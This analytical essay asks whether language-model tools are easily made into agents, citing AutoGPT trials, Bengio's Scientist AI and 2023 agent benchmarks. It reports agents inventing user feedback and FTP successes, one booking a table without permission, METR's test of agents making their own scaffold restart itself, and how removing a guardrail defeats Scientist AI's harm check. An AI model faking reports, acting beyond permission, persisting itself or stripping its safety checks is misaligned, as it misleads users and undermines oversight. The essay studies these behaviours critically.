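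Hobbyists' experiments provide very little evidence that agents are more useful than tools. In the invented example from earlier, a market summary is worth $200 to a firm. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time and its other costs are unchanged, the expected value of its work is $20. Each run costs $25: $5 to run the agent, $10 for the analyst's time and $10 in expected damage. The firm therefore loses $5 per run on average, while the tool earns it $107. A hobbyist who would pay $20 to see what the program does bears only the $5 running cost and comes out $15 ahead. That choice shows curiosity about agents, and the hobbyist would make it even if tools were far better for every practical purpose.

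AutoGPT's popularity among hobbyists therefore doesn't confirm the preference claim, nor does its lack of business use refute it, because an agent that works this poorly falls under Gwern's exception.

Mowshowitz believed that firms would come to prefer agents, but his reasons had little to do with AutoGPT's record. The writer Sarah Constantin had argued that the financial incentives to solve the remaining problems were not very strong. Mowshowitz replied that the problems might be harder than he expected, but he couldn't imagine there being no payoff for solving them.

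He also expected the change to be slow at first. Assistants from Microsoft and Google would overshadow agents for a while, and a person would approve what they did. The most successful agents would handle narrow tasks with familiar methods and often ask for help. Economic pressure would lead firms to give agents more authority only later. His rough guess was that important economic effects would begin once people had good access to a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if that access took long to arrive. This forecast fits the preference claim, but the events of April 2023 could not yet test it.

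### Bengio's AI that only forms theories

The confirming reading soon had a concrete proposal to criticise. On 7 May 2023, Bengio, in *AI Scientists*, suggested building AI systems that explain the world and never act in it. His model was a scientist who reads everything and proposes theories but never runs an experiment. A neural network would learn to estimate P(theory | data), the probability of each theory given everything people have observed. A second network would answer questions by averaging over the theories:

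P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose one theory of a disease has a 70% probability and implies that a drug has a 90% chance of working, while a rival theory has a 30% probability and implies a 20% chance. Weighting each prediction by its theory's probability gives the drug a 69% chance of working (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). Bengio valued the caution of counting both theories because a system that relied only on the likelier one would be overconfident.

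Bengio called the second network the "AI Agent", because people can use its answers to act. If the question contains a goal and the latest measurements of the surroundings, the answer can be the next action. He considered the network that only produces theories to be the safest kind of AI, and suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless someone proved them safe. He admitted that a safe design would not stop others from building unsafe systems to gain an advantage in war or business.

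A day later, someone reposted the proposal on a forum and recommended Gwern's essay as the best response to it. One commenter liked the proposal but thought the remaining step to an agent might be as small as putting an AI Scientist inside a program like AutoGPT. Bengio had mentioned international agreements on human cloning as a possible example to follow. The commenter replied that cloning is easier to give up because it repels people more than AI agents do and is less useful economically. *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"* argued that even without a loop, people with bad intentions can do great harm with a tool's answers.

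The critics had in mind a simple way to turn a predictor into an agent. A program lists possible actions, queries the predictor for the probability that each will achieve the goal, carries out the action with the highest probability, and includes the result in the next query. The predictor needs no preferences about outcomes because the program chooses the action.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues address this possibility in their 2025 paper, which develops the proposal under the name Scientist AI. They write that a user could turn the system into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and using "external scaffolding" to carry out the answers. Their technical remedy is a guardrail, a second copy of the Scientist AI that estimates the risk of each answer and blocks any above a set threshold. They add that technical measures alone cannot deal with these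 risks, and they also call for laws and international treaties.

In a comment under a forum summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic argued that the line between predictor and agent was too thin to matter much, because a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess-playing agent as soon as someone treats its ratings as moves. Someone replied that the distinction matters in training, because a system that developers reward for what its actions achieve over long periods is more likely to become a dangerous agent than one they score only on its answers. Both can be right, since the critic was describing how people use a model and the reply was about which drives a model acquires.

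Bengio's later work keeps these problems apart. In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, he presents the system as a monitor that could reject dangerous actions by other agents, and does not mention people adding a loop to it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues draw the distinction more explicitly in a July 2026 paper. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden aims of its own. Their guarantee excludes deliberate misuse by people and the safety of any agent built on top of the predictor.

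In the Scientist AI design, code around the predictor supplies whatever agency the system needs. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. AutoGPT had the same basic structure. Scientist AI adds a check before each action and a predictor trained to have no preference about the outcome.

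The check compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of harm. If that probability is 1% when the system stays silent and 3% when it answers, the log-odds rise by about 1.1. This exceeds the threshold of 1, so the system withholds the answer. If the probability when it answers is 2%, the rise is only 0.7 and the system releases it. But the check is part of the surrounding code, so whoever controls that code can raise the threshold or delete the comparison.

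By spring 2026, Bengio himself planned to turn the predictor into an agent as his next step. He told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that agents were what "the world is demanding and building". The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the old criticism that such a conversion would be too easy. Bengio answered that he intended to do more or less exactly that while keeping the safety guarantees. The same network would choose actions and estimate their harm, and its training would keep it from choosing actions that exploit mistakes in the harm estimates. He conceded that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail", and said that preventing this would take international agreements.

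## The case that useful agency is hard to add

The poor results of AutoGPT and BabyAGI support the view that an agent loop is easy to write but hard to make useful. Reviewers who gave the programs ordinary computer tasks in 2023 mostly got invented facts, unfinished work and runs that did not end.

### What reviewers got

Avram Piltch tested both programs for Tom's Hardware in April 2023. In his most successful AutoGPT session, he asked the agent to design a three-page website for a fictional web design company, including a privacy policy stating that the company collected no user data. He also made stopping a goal, in case the program would otherwise keep running. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, it had produced all three pages. It had invented a team of experienced developers to praise on the home page, and its privacy policy listed names, addresses and browsing behaviour among the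 data the company would collect.

Another AutoGPT agent, assigned to write a Windows tutorial, drafted one on the Windows 11 Start menu and then proposed testing it on a group of users. Piltch was curious how it would find any and approved the step. About ten seconds later, the agent reported that it had refined the tutorial based on their feedback. It had barely changed the text, and Piltch had no doubt that it had consulted no users. The tutorial also confused the Start menu with Start11, a separate program.

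Piltch asked BabyAGI for five Windows 11 how-tos. It listed topics and wrote the first how-to, then changed the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had just covered. It kept finding new topics until Piltch stopped it.

New Atlas' *The insane promise* describes an AutoGPT agent that had to find songs for a singalong. The agent chose five easy campfire songs and saved their lyrics and chords. It then spent at least ten steps browsing music websites for more songs without adding any, until the reviewer stopped it. A second agent worked on a birthday card for ten minutes and returned only the reviewer's own text and three short bullet points about the design. A third was supposed to find technology stories, but it could not interpret the websites it visited and was soon repeating Google searches without making progress.

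The reviewer also gave the song task to ChatGPT with web access. It quickly returned a list of songs with links to song sheets, but none of the links worked. AutoGPT had delivered song sheets, so it did more of this task than ChatGPT, although it failed to stop when it was done. The reviewer nevertheless saw the comparison as a sign of how wasteful AutoGPT was.

Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, had a better experience with AutoGPT, which he describes in The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent*. He asked it to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two. When Google gave poor results, the agent changed its code to use a different search engine and tried again. O'Dell reports that it then booked a table, which he had not requested. The booking may not have been real, since the article mentions no confirmation from the restaurant and Piltch's agent had reported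 a user test that never took place. If it was real, the agent had made a commitment on O'Dell's behalf without permission.

AutoGPT may also have contributed little to some of the successes people reported. Joshua Browder, chief executive of the consumer app DoNotPay, gave it access to his bank account and email and said it had saved him $217.85. New Atlas suspected that DoNotPay's own software had done most of the work.

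The reviewers' bills suggest that most of these runs did not use GPT-4. The song agent made 94 requests for about 45 cents, or roughly half a cent each. At GPT-4's price of three cents per 1,000 tokens read, half a cent pays for about 160 tokens, far fewer than AutoGPT's standard prompt contained. Most of the requests must have gone to a cheaper model, probably GPT-3.5. O'Dell paid less than 20 cents for a couple of hours of use, which also suggests a cheaper model. These trials are therefore better evidence about GPT-3.5 in a loop than about GPT-4.

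### Lost records and missing facts

The model had no information about earlier work except what the scaffold sent it again, and both programs selected that information poorly. BabyAGI sent the names of a few related tasks but no count of the how-tos it had finished. Piltch's request for five how-tos appeared only in the objective, and nothing required the model to keep its first choice of topics when it revised the task list. One would expect this design to cause the constant restarts even if the model could count the how-tos correctly.

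Another weakness of AutoGPT was that its memory search retrieved the stored texts most similar to the latest one, which are not always the ones the next decision depends on. Suppose the song agent's latest text has the embedding (3, 4). A note about searching for campfire songs has (4, 3), and a note that all five song sheets are finished has (4, −3). Their similarities to the latest text are 0.96 and 0, so the scaffold retrieves only the first note. The model's input then describes a search in progress and doesn't mention that the work is complete. If the agent searches again, it adds another note about searching, which makes the next retrieval even more likely to miss the note that the song sheets are finished.

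Mowshowitz thought that loops would be "easy enough to fix", and a scaffold can stop some of them by counting identical commands and interrupting the run after the third. But the song agent was visiting various websites, so its commands probably differed. Stopping it would have required judging whether more searching was improving the result, and the model was the only part of the system that could do that.

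AutoGPT's instructions caused some of the invented facts. Piltch noted that a human designer would have asked about the company. AutoGPT's standard prompt told the model to work without the user's help, so it filled the gaps with generic claims. Piltch could have added details at any approval step, but a user who has to anticipate every missing fact is doing much of the agent's work. A scaffold that let the model ask questions would have prevented some of these errors.

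The privacy policy is a different case, because Piltch had stated the relevant fact and the agent contradicted it. This may be because the agent planned to hand the web pages to a second agent, which may never have received Piltch's instruction.

### Self-criticism and imitation

AutoGPT relied on the model to catch its own mistakes. During the website task, the model wrote in its criticism field that the information in the privacy policy had to be "absolutely accurate", but it did not then correct the policy. A model that reviews its own work usually has the same information and misconceptions as when it wrote it. If it confuses the Start menu with Start11, it probably won't notice that mistake in a tutorial it wrote.

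Self-criticism works better for faults that are visible in the text. A model asked for a poem that does not rhyme may write one that does, then recognise the mistake when asked to check. To catch mistakes about the outside world, a model usually needs outside information. O'Dell's agent got some when an unsuccessful search showed that it needed to try something else, but the tutorial agent had only feedback that the model had made up.

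The way language models learn may explain why it made up the feedback. In written accounts of projects, a plan to consult users is usually followed by a description of what changed as a result. A model trained to continue text can produce that description even if no one consulted a user. Reinforcement learning could discourage this if the reward depended on whether real readers could follow the tutorial, but would encourage it if the reward depended only on how convincing the report sounded.

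Ordinary text also leaves out much of the work behind it. A published tutorial rarely includes the hour its author spent trying out menus and correcting mistakes. Herd later said that progress had been slower than he predicted in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* partly because people rely heavily on step-by-step reasoning but do not write enough of it down for models to learn the skill from standard training text. Developers therefore had to train models specifically to reason in steps.

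Herd's other reason was that agents were bad at reading web pages. He had expected language models to cope with the pages' code, but it was often messy, and early agents could not view the page as an image. Programmers spent much of their time working around the resulting failures. New Atlas's agents got stuck on websites in this way, so some of what looked like poor planning may have been an inability to read the page.

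### How errors add up

Even an agent that usually gets each step right can fail most long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single error ruins the run, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% reliability per step, a 20-step run succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The 95% is an illustration, because none of the reviewers measured the reliability of individual steps.

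The same formula also gives grounds for optimism. The number of steps an agent can complete with even odds is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

which is roughly 0.7 divided by the error rate when errors are rare. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5% raises this number from about 14 to about 138.

| Error rate per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 50 steps | Steps with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 14 |
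| 1% | 82% | 61% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 78% | 138 |

A modest improvement can therefore change which system a firm should choose. In the earlier invented example, a market summary is worth $200, the tool has a net value of $107, and the agent costs $25 per run in fees, checking and expected damage. If the agent needs 20 steps, its net value is $47 with a 5% error rate per step and $139 with a 1% rate. It becomes more valuable than the tool when the error rate falls to about 2%. Someone who tried agents shortly before that point could reasonably conclude that they were useless, but that conclusion would soon be wrong.

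The number of steps can fall too. Mowshowitz described AutoGPT as dividing a task until each piece was small enough for the model to do directly, and he expected those pieces to grow. If a better model does in one step what used to take five, a 20-step task takes four steps. Even at 95% reliability per step, the agent then succeeds 81% of the time.

The formula doesn't account for error correction. If the agent notices and repairs four out of five errors, an error rate of 5% has the same effect as one of 1%, and success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Repairs take extra steps and money, but they can make a long run possible even if the model makes errors just as often. Information from outside matters because it can help the agent find those errors. O'Dell's agent could recover from a bad search because the search results revealed the problem. A check prone to the same mistakes as the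 model might catch only one error in five, which would raise success over 20 steps to 44%.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in practice a model may handle some tasks well and others badly. Suppose it never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 10% of the steps in the other half. Its average reliability is still 95% per step, but it completes 56% of all 20-step tasks instead of 36%. Almost all the successes come from the half without errors. Retrying the other tasks may not help much, because the model is likely to fail again for the same reason.

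One error can also make the next more likely. Piltch's website agent talked about uploading its files to a server, although Piltch had given it no login details and knew of no command it could use to do so. It uploaded nothing, but its next thoughts referred to "our successes with FTP(S) transfer" (FTP is a method for sending files to a server). Once a false statement is in the context window, the model can treat it as an established fact. The error rate then rises as the run goes on, which makes the simple formula too optimistic.

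Other mistakes do no harm. The song agent replaced one of its five songs without saying so and split the rest oddly across files, but the reviewer still considered the result close enough. Similar mistakes would matter more in a program that moves money.

### Constantin's missing ingredients

In April 2023, Sarah Constantin published an essay explaining why she did not expect AI to kill everyone. According to Mowshowitz, she accepted that people could in principle build a powerful, goal-driven AI and that it would be extremely dangerous. But she did not expect one in the 2020s and thought it unlikely in the 2030s, because existing systems lacked two ingredients that nobody was close to supplying. She considered programs like AutoGPT at best a pale imitation of real agents.

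The first ingredient was a causal model of the world. An agent has to predict what its own actions will change, and a correlation does not tell it that. Entrepreneur-GPT, for example, had to grow a Twitter account. Suppose accounts that post often have more followers. Frequent posting may attract followers, or popular people may simply have more to announce. Observation gives the agent

P(many followers | posts often)

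but to choose an action it needs

P(many followers | do(post often))

where "do" means that the agent itself changes how often the account posts. The two can differ greatly, and more observations of the same kind may not reveal by how much. Experiments can, if the agent is able to run them and keep track of the results.

The second ingredient was a goal that survives a change in how the system represents the world. Constantin gave the example of a chess program trained on one format for describing the game. It generally cannot use what it has learned when given the same position in another format. A person who wants to win at chess keeps that goal whether the board is made of wood, drawn on a screen or described in words. An agent that learns new concepts as it works needs something similar, or the meaning of its goal may change.

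Engineers can get around the chess problem by adding a program that converts pictures of boards into the format the chess program uses. The combined system can then play from pictures, but it was the engineers who recognised that both formats describe the same game. A scaffold similarly helps a language model by repeating the user's goal in every request. The wording stays the same, but the model still has to work out what the goal means in each new situation.

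Mowshowitz agreed that AutoGPT lacked robust goals and called this a "key and perhaps fatal weakness", but he expected scaffolds to supply them, at least to the degree that people have them. He thought this would take more than a day's work by someone who could not program, but that years of tinkering by the whole internet would be enough. He expected causal reasoning to emerge without anyone aiming for it, because he could not see how a working model of the world could leave out causes. He was confident that the prospect of profit would keep people working on both problems.

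His argument from profit is the strongest of these, but it only shows that people will keep trying. His argument about causes is weaker, since a model can predict a lot from correlations and still be wrong about what happens when it intervenes. But text describes many causes and experiments, and video games would let a system easily run its own experiments. Whether that is enough depends on what a model learns from such material, and nobody could settle that by argument in 2023.

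Mowshowitz also discussed Constantin's observation that people spend much of their time following familiar routines on a kind of autopilot, and only sometimes stop to think a problem through. He thought AutoGPT with a good enough model could plausibly handle the routine work. Constantin's objection is therefore more about how inventive or dangerous an agent can become than about whether it can be useful. The press trials are stronger evidence against usefulness than her theory is, because the programs did badly even at collecting song sheets and building a three-page website, which are routine tasks.

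About a year later, in *Rethinking AI*, Constantin withdrew much of her argument and said she now expected the industry to build fully intelligent minds sooner or later. She had assumed that researchers who departed from the standard approach would struggle to find money and respect, but investors then funded AI-trained robots, which she had considered a poor business. One company, Figure AI, raised $675 million. She concluded that individuals may be lazy or narrow-minded, but that when the reward is large enough, whoever solves the problem has the advantage.

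Constantin had come to agree with Mowshowitz about incentives, but not because agents had started to work. She still believed that people and other mammals had a special ability to pursue goals, which she did not fully understand, and that no AI model of the time had this ability. She also still thought that mastering the physical world would require interacting with it.

### How much one attempt can prove

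AutoGPT and BabyAGI were quick first attempts. The more likely a first attempt was to fail even if useful agents were within reach, the weaker their failure is as evidence that useful agency is hard to add.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a good scaffold could turn an existing model into a useful agent. Even if one could, a program written in a few days might still have a 90% chance of failing. If none could, the program would certainly fail. Seeing it fail therefore lowers the probability only from 50% to 47%. A year of failure by many well-funded teams would be much stronger evidence. If that had only a 30% chance of happening when a good scaffold could work, it would lower the probability from 50% to 23%.

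The first failure is stronger evidence if the details of the scaffold hardly matter. In that case, a model that could work through a long task would have shown it even in a crude loop. If a crude loop would have failed only half the time with a capable enough model, its failure lowers the probability to 33%. But the details did matter somewhat. The programmer who rewrote AutoGPT's prompt added a single field that stopped agents from losing information, and BabyAGI could have kept a simple count of finished how-tos. Such repairs would have removed some of the failures reviewers saw, but not the model's misconceptions about Windows.

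The failures count most directly against the ease claim, that a little code around a model is enough to make a useful agent. It was not enough for the models and tasks in these trials. The failures don't count against the attempt claim or the preference claim, since neither depends on the first agents working well. The invented user feedback and futile searches fit the training claim, since the models had learned mainly from text. But bad scaffolds and unreadable web pages could have caused similar failures, and no reviewer ran the same loop with a model trained to act.

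## What benchmarks measured in 2023

The first systematic tests of agents like AutoGPT appeared between May and November 2023. Press reviewers had each tried only a few tasks, and none had changed one part of the system while keeping the rest the same. Researchers now compared agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules.

An agent's score depends on its model, its scaffold and the tasks. If S(m, s, t) is the success rate of model m in scaffold s on tasks t, two kinds of change can affect it:

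- Model effect (new model, same scaffold): S(m₂, s, t) − S(m₁, s, t)
- Scaffold effect (new scaffold, same model): S(m, s₂, t) − S(m, s₁, t)

A scaffold can also suit some tasks and hinder others. Measuring this takes at least two scaffolds and two kinds of task. Researchers still have to allow for these effects. *Tycho* (2026), which describes an agent for puzzle games, evaluates model and scaffold together because changing the scaffold alone can change an agent's behaviour.

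Whether AutoGPT failed mostly because of its scaffold or because of GPT-4 matters most for the claim that AI tools are easy to turn into agents. Better code could have made GPT-4 a useful agent in 2023 if the scaffold was the main problem, but otherwise people had to wait for a better model.

### One loop, several models

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tested four language models in the same AutoGPT loop on two kinds of task, shopping and housework. The shopping tasks took place in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products copied from Amazon. A customer might want a two-pack of pink hair towels for under $20, and the agent succeeded if it bought a product with the right features, options and price. The housework tasks took place in ALFWorld, a simulated home where the agent acts through text commands, for example to heat a mug and put it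 on the countertop.

Yang and colleagues compared the agents with smaller programs that had learned each kind of task by imitating demonstrations, and did not include a human baseline.

| System | Shopping, 50 requests | Housework, 134 games |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT loop with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT loop with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT loop with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT loop with Vicuna, an open model | 0% | 0% |
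| Program trained on the task | 22.7% | 30.6% |

The differences among the first four rows come from the models, and they are very large in housework. Press reviewers probably used GPT-3.5 for most of their runs, so they may have seen a much weaker agent than GPT-4 would have produced. GPT-4 beat the trained program by 65 games to 41 in housework, but by only about one purchase in shopping.

The GPT-4 agent bought something for 34 of the 50 shopping requests and got 12 right. The trained program bought something every time and got about 11 right. Declining to buy has some value, since wrong purchases reduce a system's net value. Even so, a customer of the GPT-4 agent would have received 22 wrong products. The preference claim makes an exception for agents that are considerably worse, so it does not predict that anyone would use such an agent.

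Yang and colleagues also changed the scaffold slightly. The agents did poorly when the prompt only described the available actions, and much better when it included one to three examples. In another version, the scaffold passed on suggestions from the trained program. Five suggestions per step raised GPT-4's success rate in the shop from 24% to 32%. In housework, one suggestion per step raised GPT-4's success rate from 48.5% to 51.5% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 7.5% to 3%, because GPT-3.5 often followed the trained program in repeating useless actions.

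In August, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 models on 1,091 tasks in eight environments. The models had to operate a computer, query a database, search a store of linked facts, play a card game, solve riddles by asking yes-or-no questions, do housework in ALFWorld, shop in WebShop and use other websites. The deliberately plain scaffold used ReAct's loop of thoughts and actions, had no memory search, and dropped old messages once the history exceeded 3,500 tokens.

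A model's overall score was the average of eight ratios,

(1/8) Σ xᵢ / x̄ᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's score in environment i and x̄ᵢ is the average score of all 27 models there. GPT-4 scored 4.01, GPT-3.5 scored 2.32, and the open models averaged 0.51. GPT-4 was therefore about four times as good as the average model, but the average model was very poor. GPT-4 completed 78% of the household tasks, 42% of the computer tasks and 32% of the database tasks. Liu and colleagues, who gave no human baseline, concluded that it was not yet a practically usable agent.

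A better scaffold could have prevented some of the failures. Across all models, 53% of database runs ended because a reply had the wrong format and the scaffold didn't let the model try again. The riddles were a harder problem. In 83% of those runs, the model used up its turns or repeated itself, much as AutoGPT had when a reviewer asked it to find songs.

Liu and colleagues used one loop throughout, so they could measure model effects but not what a better loop would add. Comparing their results with Yang's gives a rough idea, because both studies used ALFWorld. GPT-4 solved 48.5% of the games in AutoGPT's loop and 78% in the plain one. GPT-3.5 went from 7.5% to 16%, and Claude from 8.2% to 58%. The studies used different sets of games, different prompts and possibly different model versions, so the loop may not explain the whole difference. But Claude's 50-point gap is hard to explain unless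 the scaffold accounts for much of it. Yang and colleagues suspected that Claude and GPT-3.5 had done badly because their prompts did not demonstrate a complete task, whereas the AgentBench prompts usually included a simple worked example.

### A single line in the prompt

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured a scaffold effect directly in *WebArena*. They built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a store's management pages, and wrote 812 tasks for them. In one task, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a short route between them on a map, and write the route into a project file. A program checks the file's contents, so an agent cannot pass just by reporting success.

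Five computer science students completed 78% of a sample of 170 tasks, taking 110 seconds per task on average. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 completed 11.7% of the full set and GPT-3.5 completed 8.75%. Some tasks were impossible, so the prompt included an instruction to stop if the agent believed a task could not be done. GPT-4 wrongly stopped on 55% of the tasks that were possible.

Removing the instruction raised GPT-4's overall success to 14.4%, and its success on feasible tasks from 8.6% to 13%. GPT-3.5's overall success fell to 6.2%, because many of its points had come from correctly giving up on impossible tasks, which it rarely did without the instruction. Zhou and colleagues tested both models with and without the instruction, so they could see that the scaffold's effect depended on the model.

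The agents were also inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues looked at 61 groups of similar tasks, and GPT-4 solved every version in only four of them. An agent might copy one named software project but fail to copy all of a company's projects. A user who has seen an agent succeed once therefore still has to check its work on the next, similar request.

The results partly support and partly contradict the ease claim. One line of text changed GPT-4's success on feasible tasks by half, but even with the better prompt it did far worse than the students. Programmers later got better results from the same model family. *WebOperator* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 15% in one scaffold and 35.5% in another, and an agent using the later GPT-4o at 53%.

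### A failed restart, step by step

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) investigated whether agents could earn money, copy themselves to new computers and adapt when something went wrong. Their group was then called ARC Evals and is now METR. They gave each of four agents one attempt at each of twelve tasks, which they considered easier than doing all of this. People monitored the runs, checked actions that could affect the outside world, and overrode the models' refusals. The study did not include a human baseline.

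The agents completed nine of the 48 runs and partly completed three. All nine successes came from four of the easier tasks: finding a password in a file system, making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up a vote count on Wikipedia.

One of the tasks every agent failed was making sure its own scaffold would start again within five minutes if the server restarted or the program stopped. For the test, the real scaffold ran elsewhere, and a stand-in ran on the machine the agent controlled.

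The agent built on Anthropic's model Claude began sensibly by installing cron, a standard program that runs commands on a schedule, and scheduling a script to run every five minutes. The script was supposed to start the scaffold if no running program had "scaffolding" in its name. It needed the scaffold's location on the computer, which the agent guessed incorrectly instead of looking up.

The agent then tried to test its work by stopping the scaffold. Its first command was not available on the machine, so it wrote another to list the running programs, find one whose entry contained "scaffolding", and stop it. The list would have shown the correct location, but the agent sent it straight to the next command without reading it. Kinniment and colleagues note that if the real scaffold had been on that machine, the agent would have shut itself down. The script would then have failed to restart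 it.

The script had a second flaw. On most systems, a search of this kind also finds the search command itself, because that command contains the word being searched for. The script would usually have treated the scaffold as still running even after it had stopped.

A better prompt could have prevented the wrong guess. The standard prompt for the GPT-4 agents stated the scaffold's location, but none of the three completed the task either. Two never started cron, and the third got stuck trying to contact the hosting company's support. Errors add up over a long task, so an agent still has many other chances to fail after one problem is fixed.

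The four agents allow two comparisons. The results table only numbers them, but descriptions of individual runs make it possible to work out which is which:

| Agent | Tasks completed out of 12 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple scaffold | 2 |
| GPT-4, scaffold with helper agents and a web browser | 4 |
| Pre-release GPT-4, nearly the same larger scaffold | 1 |
| Claude, similar larger scaffold | 2 |

The first two rows differ in their scaffold. The larger scaffold's two extra successes were the BBC and Wikipedia tasks, so the browser probably mattered more than the helper agents. The researchers had developed the browser while working on the BBC task, so the success on that task partly reflects how well the scaffold fitted it.

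The agents in the second and third rows use different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had trained the released version further to make it more helpful and less harmful, and Kinniment and colleagues suggested that this training may also have made it a better agent. The comparison only weakly supports the training claim, because OpenAI had not aimed the training at tasks like these, the early version had a smaller context window, and a difference of three tasks could be luck when each agent gets one attempt. Kinniment and colleagues warned that better scaffolds or further training could produce much more capable agents.

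### GPT-4 alone, with plugins and inside AutoGPT

The closest comparison between a tool and an agent built from it came in November with *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a set of 466 questions that are simple in principle but tedious to answer. One asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne in 2018. Its writer needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer, 90, on a US government website. A harder question starts with a NASA photograph of two astronauts and asks which member of the smaller-looking astronaut's training group spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes.

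Level 1 questions need at most one software tool and about five steps, Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and several software tools, and Level 3 questions can need any number of both. Mialon and colleagues gave them to GPT-4 in three forms:

- GPT-4 alone had no web access.
- AutoGPT chose its own software tools and actions, using GPT-4 as its model.
- With plugins, which are add-ons for ChatGPT, a person chose GPT-4's equipment for each question. This was either a mode for running code and reading files or up to three add-ons, often including a web browser.

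The last column below multiplies each success rate by the number of questions at that level.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question | Correct out of 466 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 | about 20 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 | about 22 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.7 | about 68 |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 | about 427 |

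AutoGPT scored barely higher overall than GPT-4 alone. It answered about eight more questions correctly at Level 1 and about five fewer at Level 2, although Level 2 questions need the kind of long, varied work people built it to do. The paper's text contradicts these numbers, describing AutoGPT as disappointing compared with GPT-4 alone even at Level 1. The numbers are probably right, because *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports a similar pattern for the 300 questions whose answers are private. On those questions, AutoGPT scored 15.1% at Level 1, against 9.7% for GPT-4 alone, and 0.6% at Level 2, against 1.9%.

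Much of the benefit of plugins came from access to information. One question asked in which city certain Vietnamese insect specimens had ended up. Without plugins, GPT-4 replied that it could not browse the internet. With a browser, it ran one search and found the answer, Saint Petersburg. AutoGPT could search the web too, so lack of access doesn't explain its low score. Mialon and colleagues suspected that its prompts and GPT-4 settings were the cause. One of the researchers worked for AutoGPT, which makes it less likely that they used the program badly.

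GPT-4 with plugins was closer to a tool than AutoGPT was. It could run several searches without approval, but a person chose its plugins and decided how to act on its answer. The comparison does not isolate the effect of autonomy, because the two systems used different software and the choice of plugins hinted at what each question required. Mialon and colleagues therefore treated the plugin score as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with well-chosen plugins.

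These results also bear on the preference claim because they include both success rates and time. A person who costs $40 an hour spends about $4.53 worth of time answering a Level 1 question. AutoGPT took longer than the person and was right about one time in seven. Even if it were free to run and its user could recognise correct answers instantly, it would save an average of 65 cents per question. Under the same assumptions, GPT-4 with plugins would save $1.37, minus the cost of the time spent choosing the plugins. If the preference claim is right, people would choose the tool, GPT-4 with plugins, in this case. Mialon and colleagues likewise judged that a person working with GPT-4 and plugins offered the best score for the time spent.

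AutoGPT's result is limited evidence of what GPT-4 could do, because other scaffolds did much better with the same model. On the private questions, *MMAC-Copilot* lists AutoGPT at 5%, Chamomile at 14.7% and FRIDAY at 24.3%. If the versions of GPT-4 were comparable, switching from AutoGPT to FRIDAY raised the score almost fivefold, which is strong evidence that AutoGPT failed to use much of GPT-4's ability. Even so, FRIDAY failed about three-quarters of the questions, which people nearly always answered correctly.

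Scores have risen a great deal since. In October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a top score of 65% on the 165 public questions. The researchers tested models in two scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold still affected some models' scores. GPT-4.1 scored about 50% in both, but on *GAIA Benchmark*, the project's online ranking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its high reasoning setting scored 64% in one and 36% in the other.

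### Voyager's success in Minecraft

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, May 2023) had already shown that a scaffold could make GPT-4 a capable agent without further training. The agent, also called Voyager, played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools to obtain better materials, from wood through stone and iron to diamond.

Voyager worked in a cycle that began with GPT-4 proposing a task suited to the agent's possessions, surroundings and earlier successes. GPT-4 then wrote a program to carry out the task. The scaffold ran the program and returned any error messages along with information from the game, for example that the agent needed seven more iron ingots. A separate GPT-4 call checked the game state to see whether the task was complete. If not, GPT-4 rewrote the program, and after four failed rounds the agent moved on to another task. The scaffold saved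 successful programs in a library and retrieved them later for similar tasks.

AutoGPT could not play Minecraft, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt it for the game and gave it the same game information and error messages as their own agent, Voyager. Over three runs, Voyager needed an average of 6 rounds of prompting to make a wooden tool and 21 to make an iron one, while AutoGPT needed 92 and 135. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of its three runs.

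The researchers then set four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, such as making a compass, and allowed three attempts at each:

| Agent | Successful attempts out of 12 |
|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 4 |
| Voyager without its library | 11 |
| Voyager | 12 |

Voyager's skill library helped AutoGPT, but Voyager did almost as well without it, though more slowly. Most of Voyager's advantage on these tasks must have come from the rest of its scaffold.

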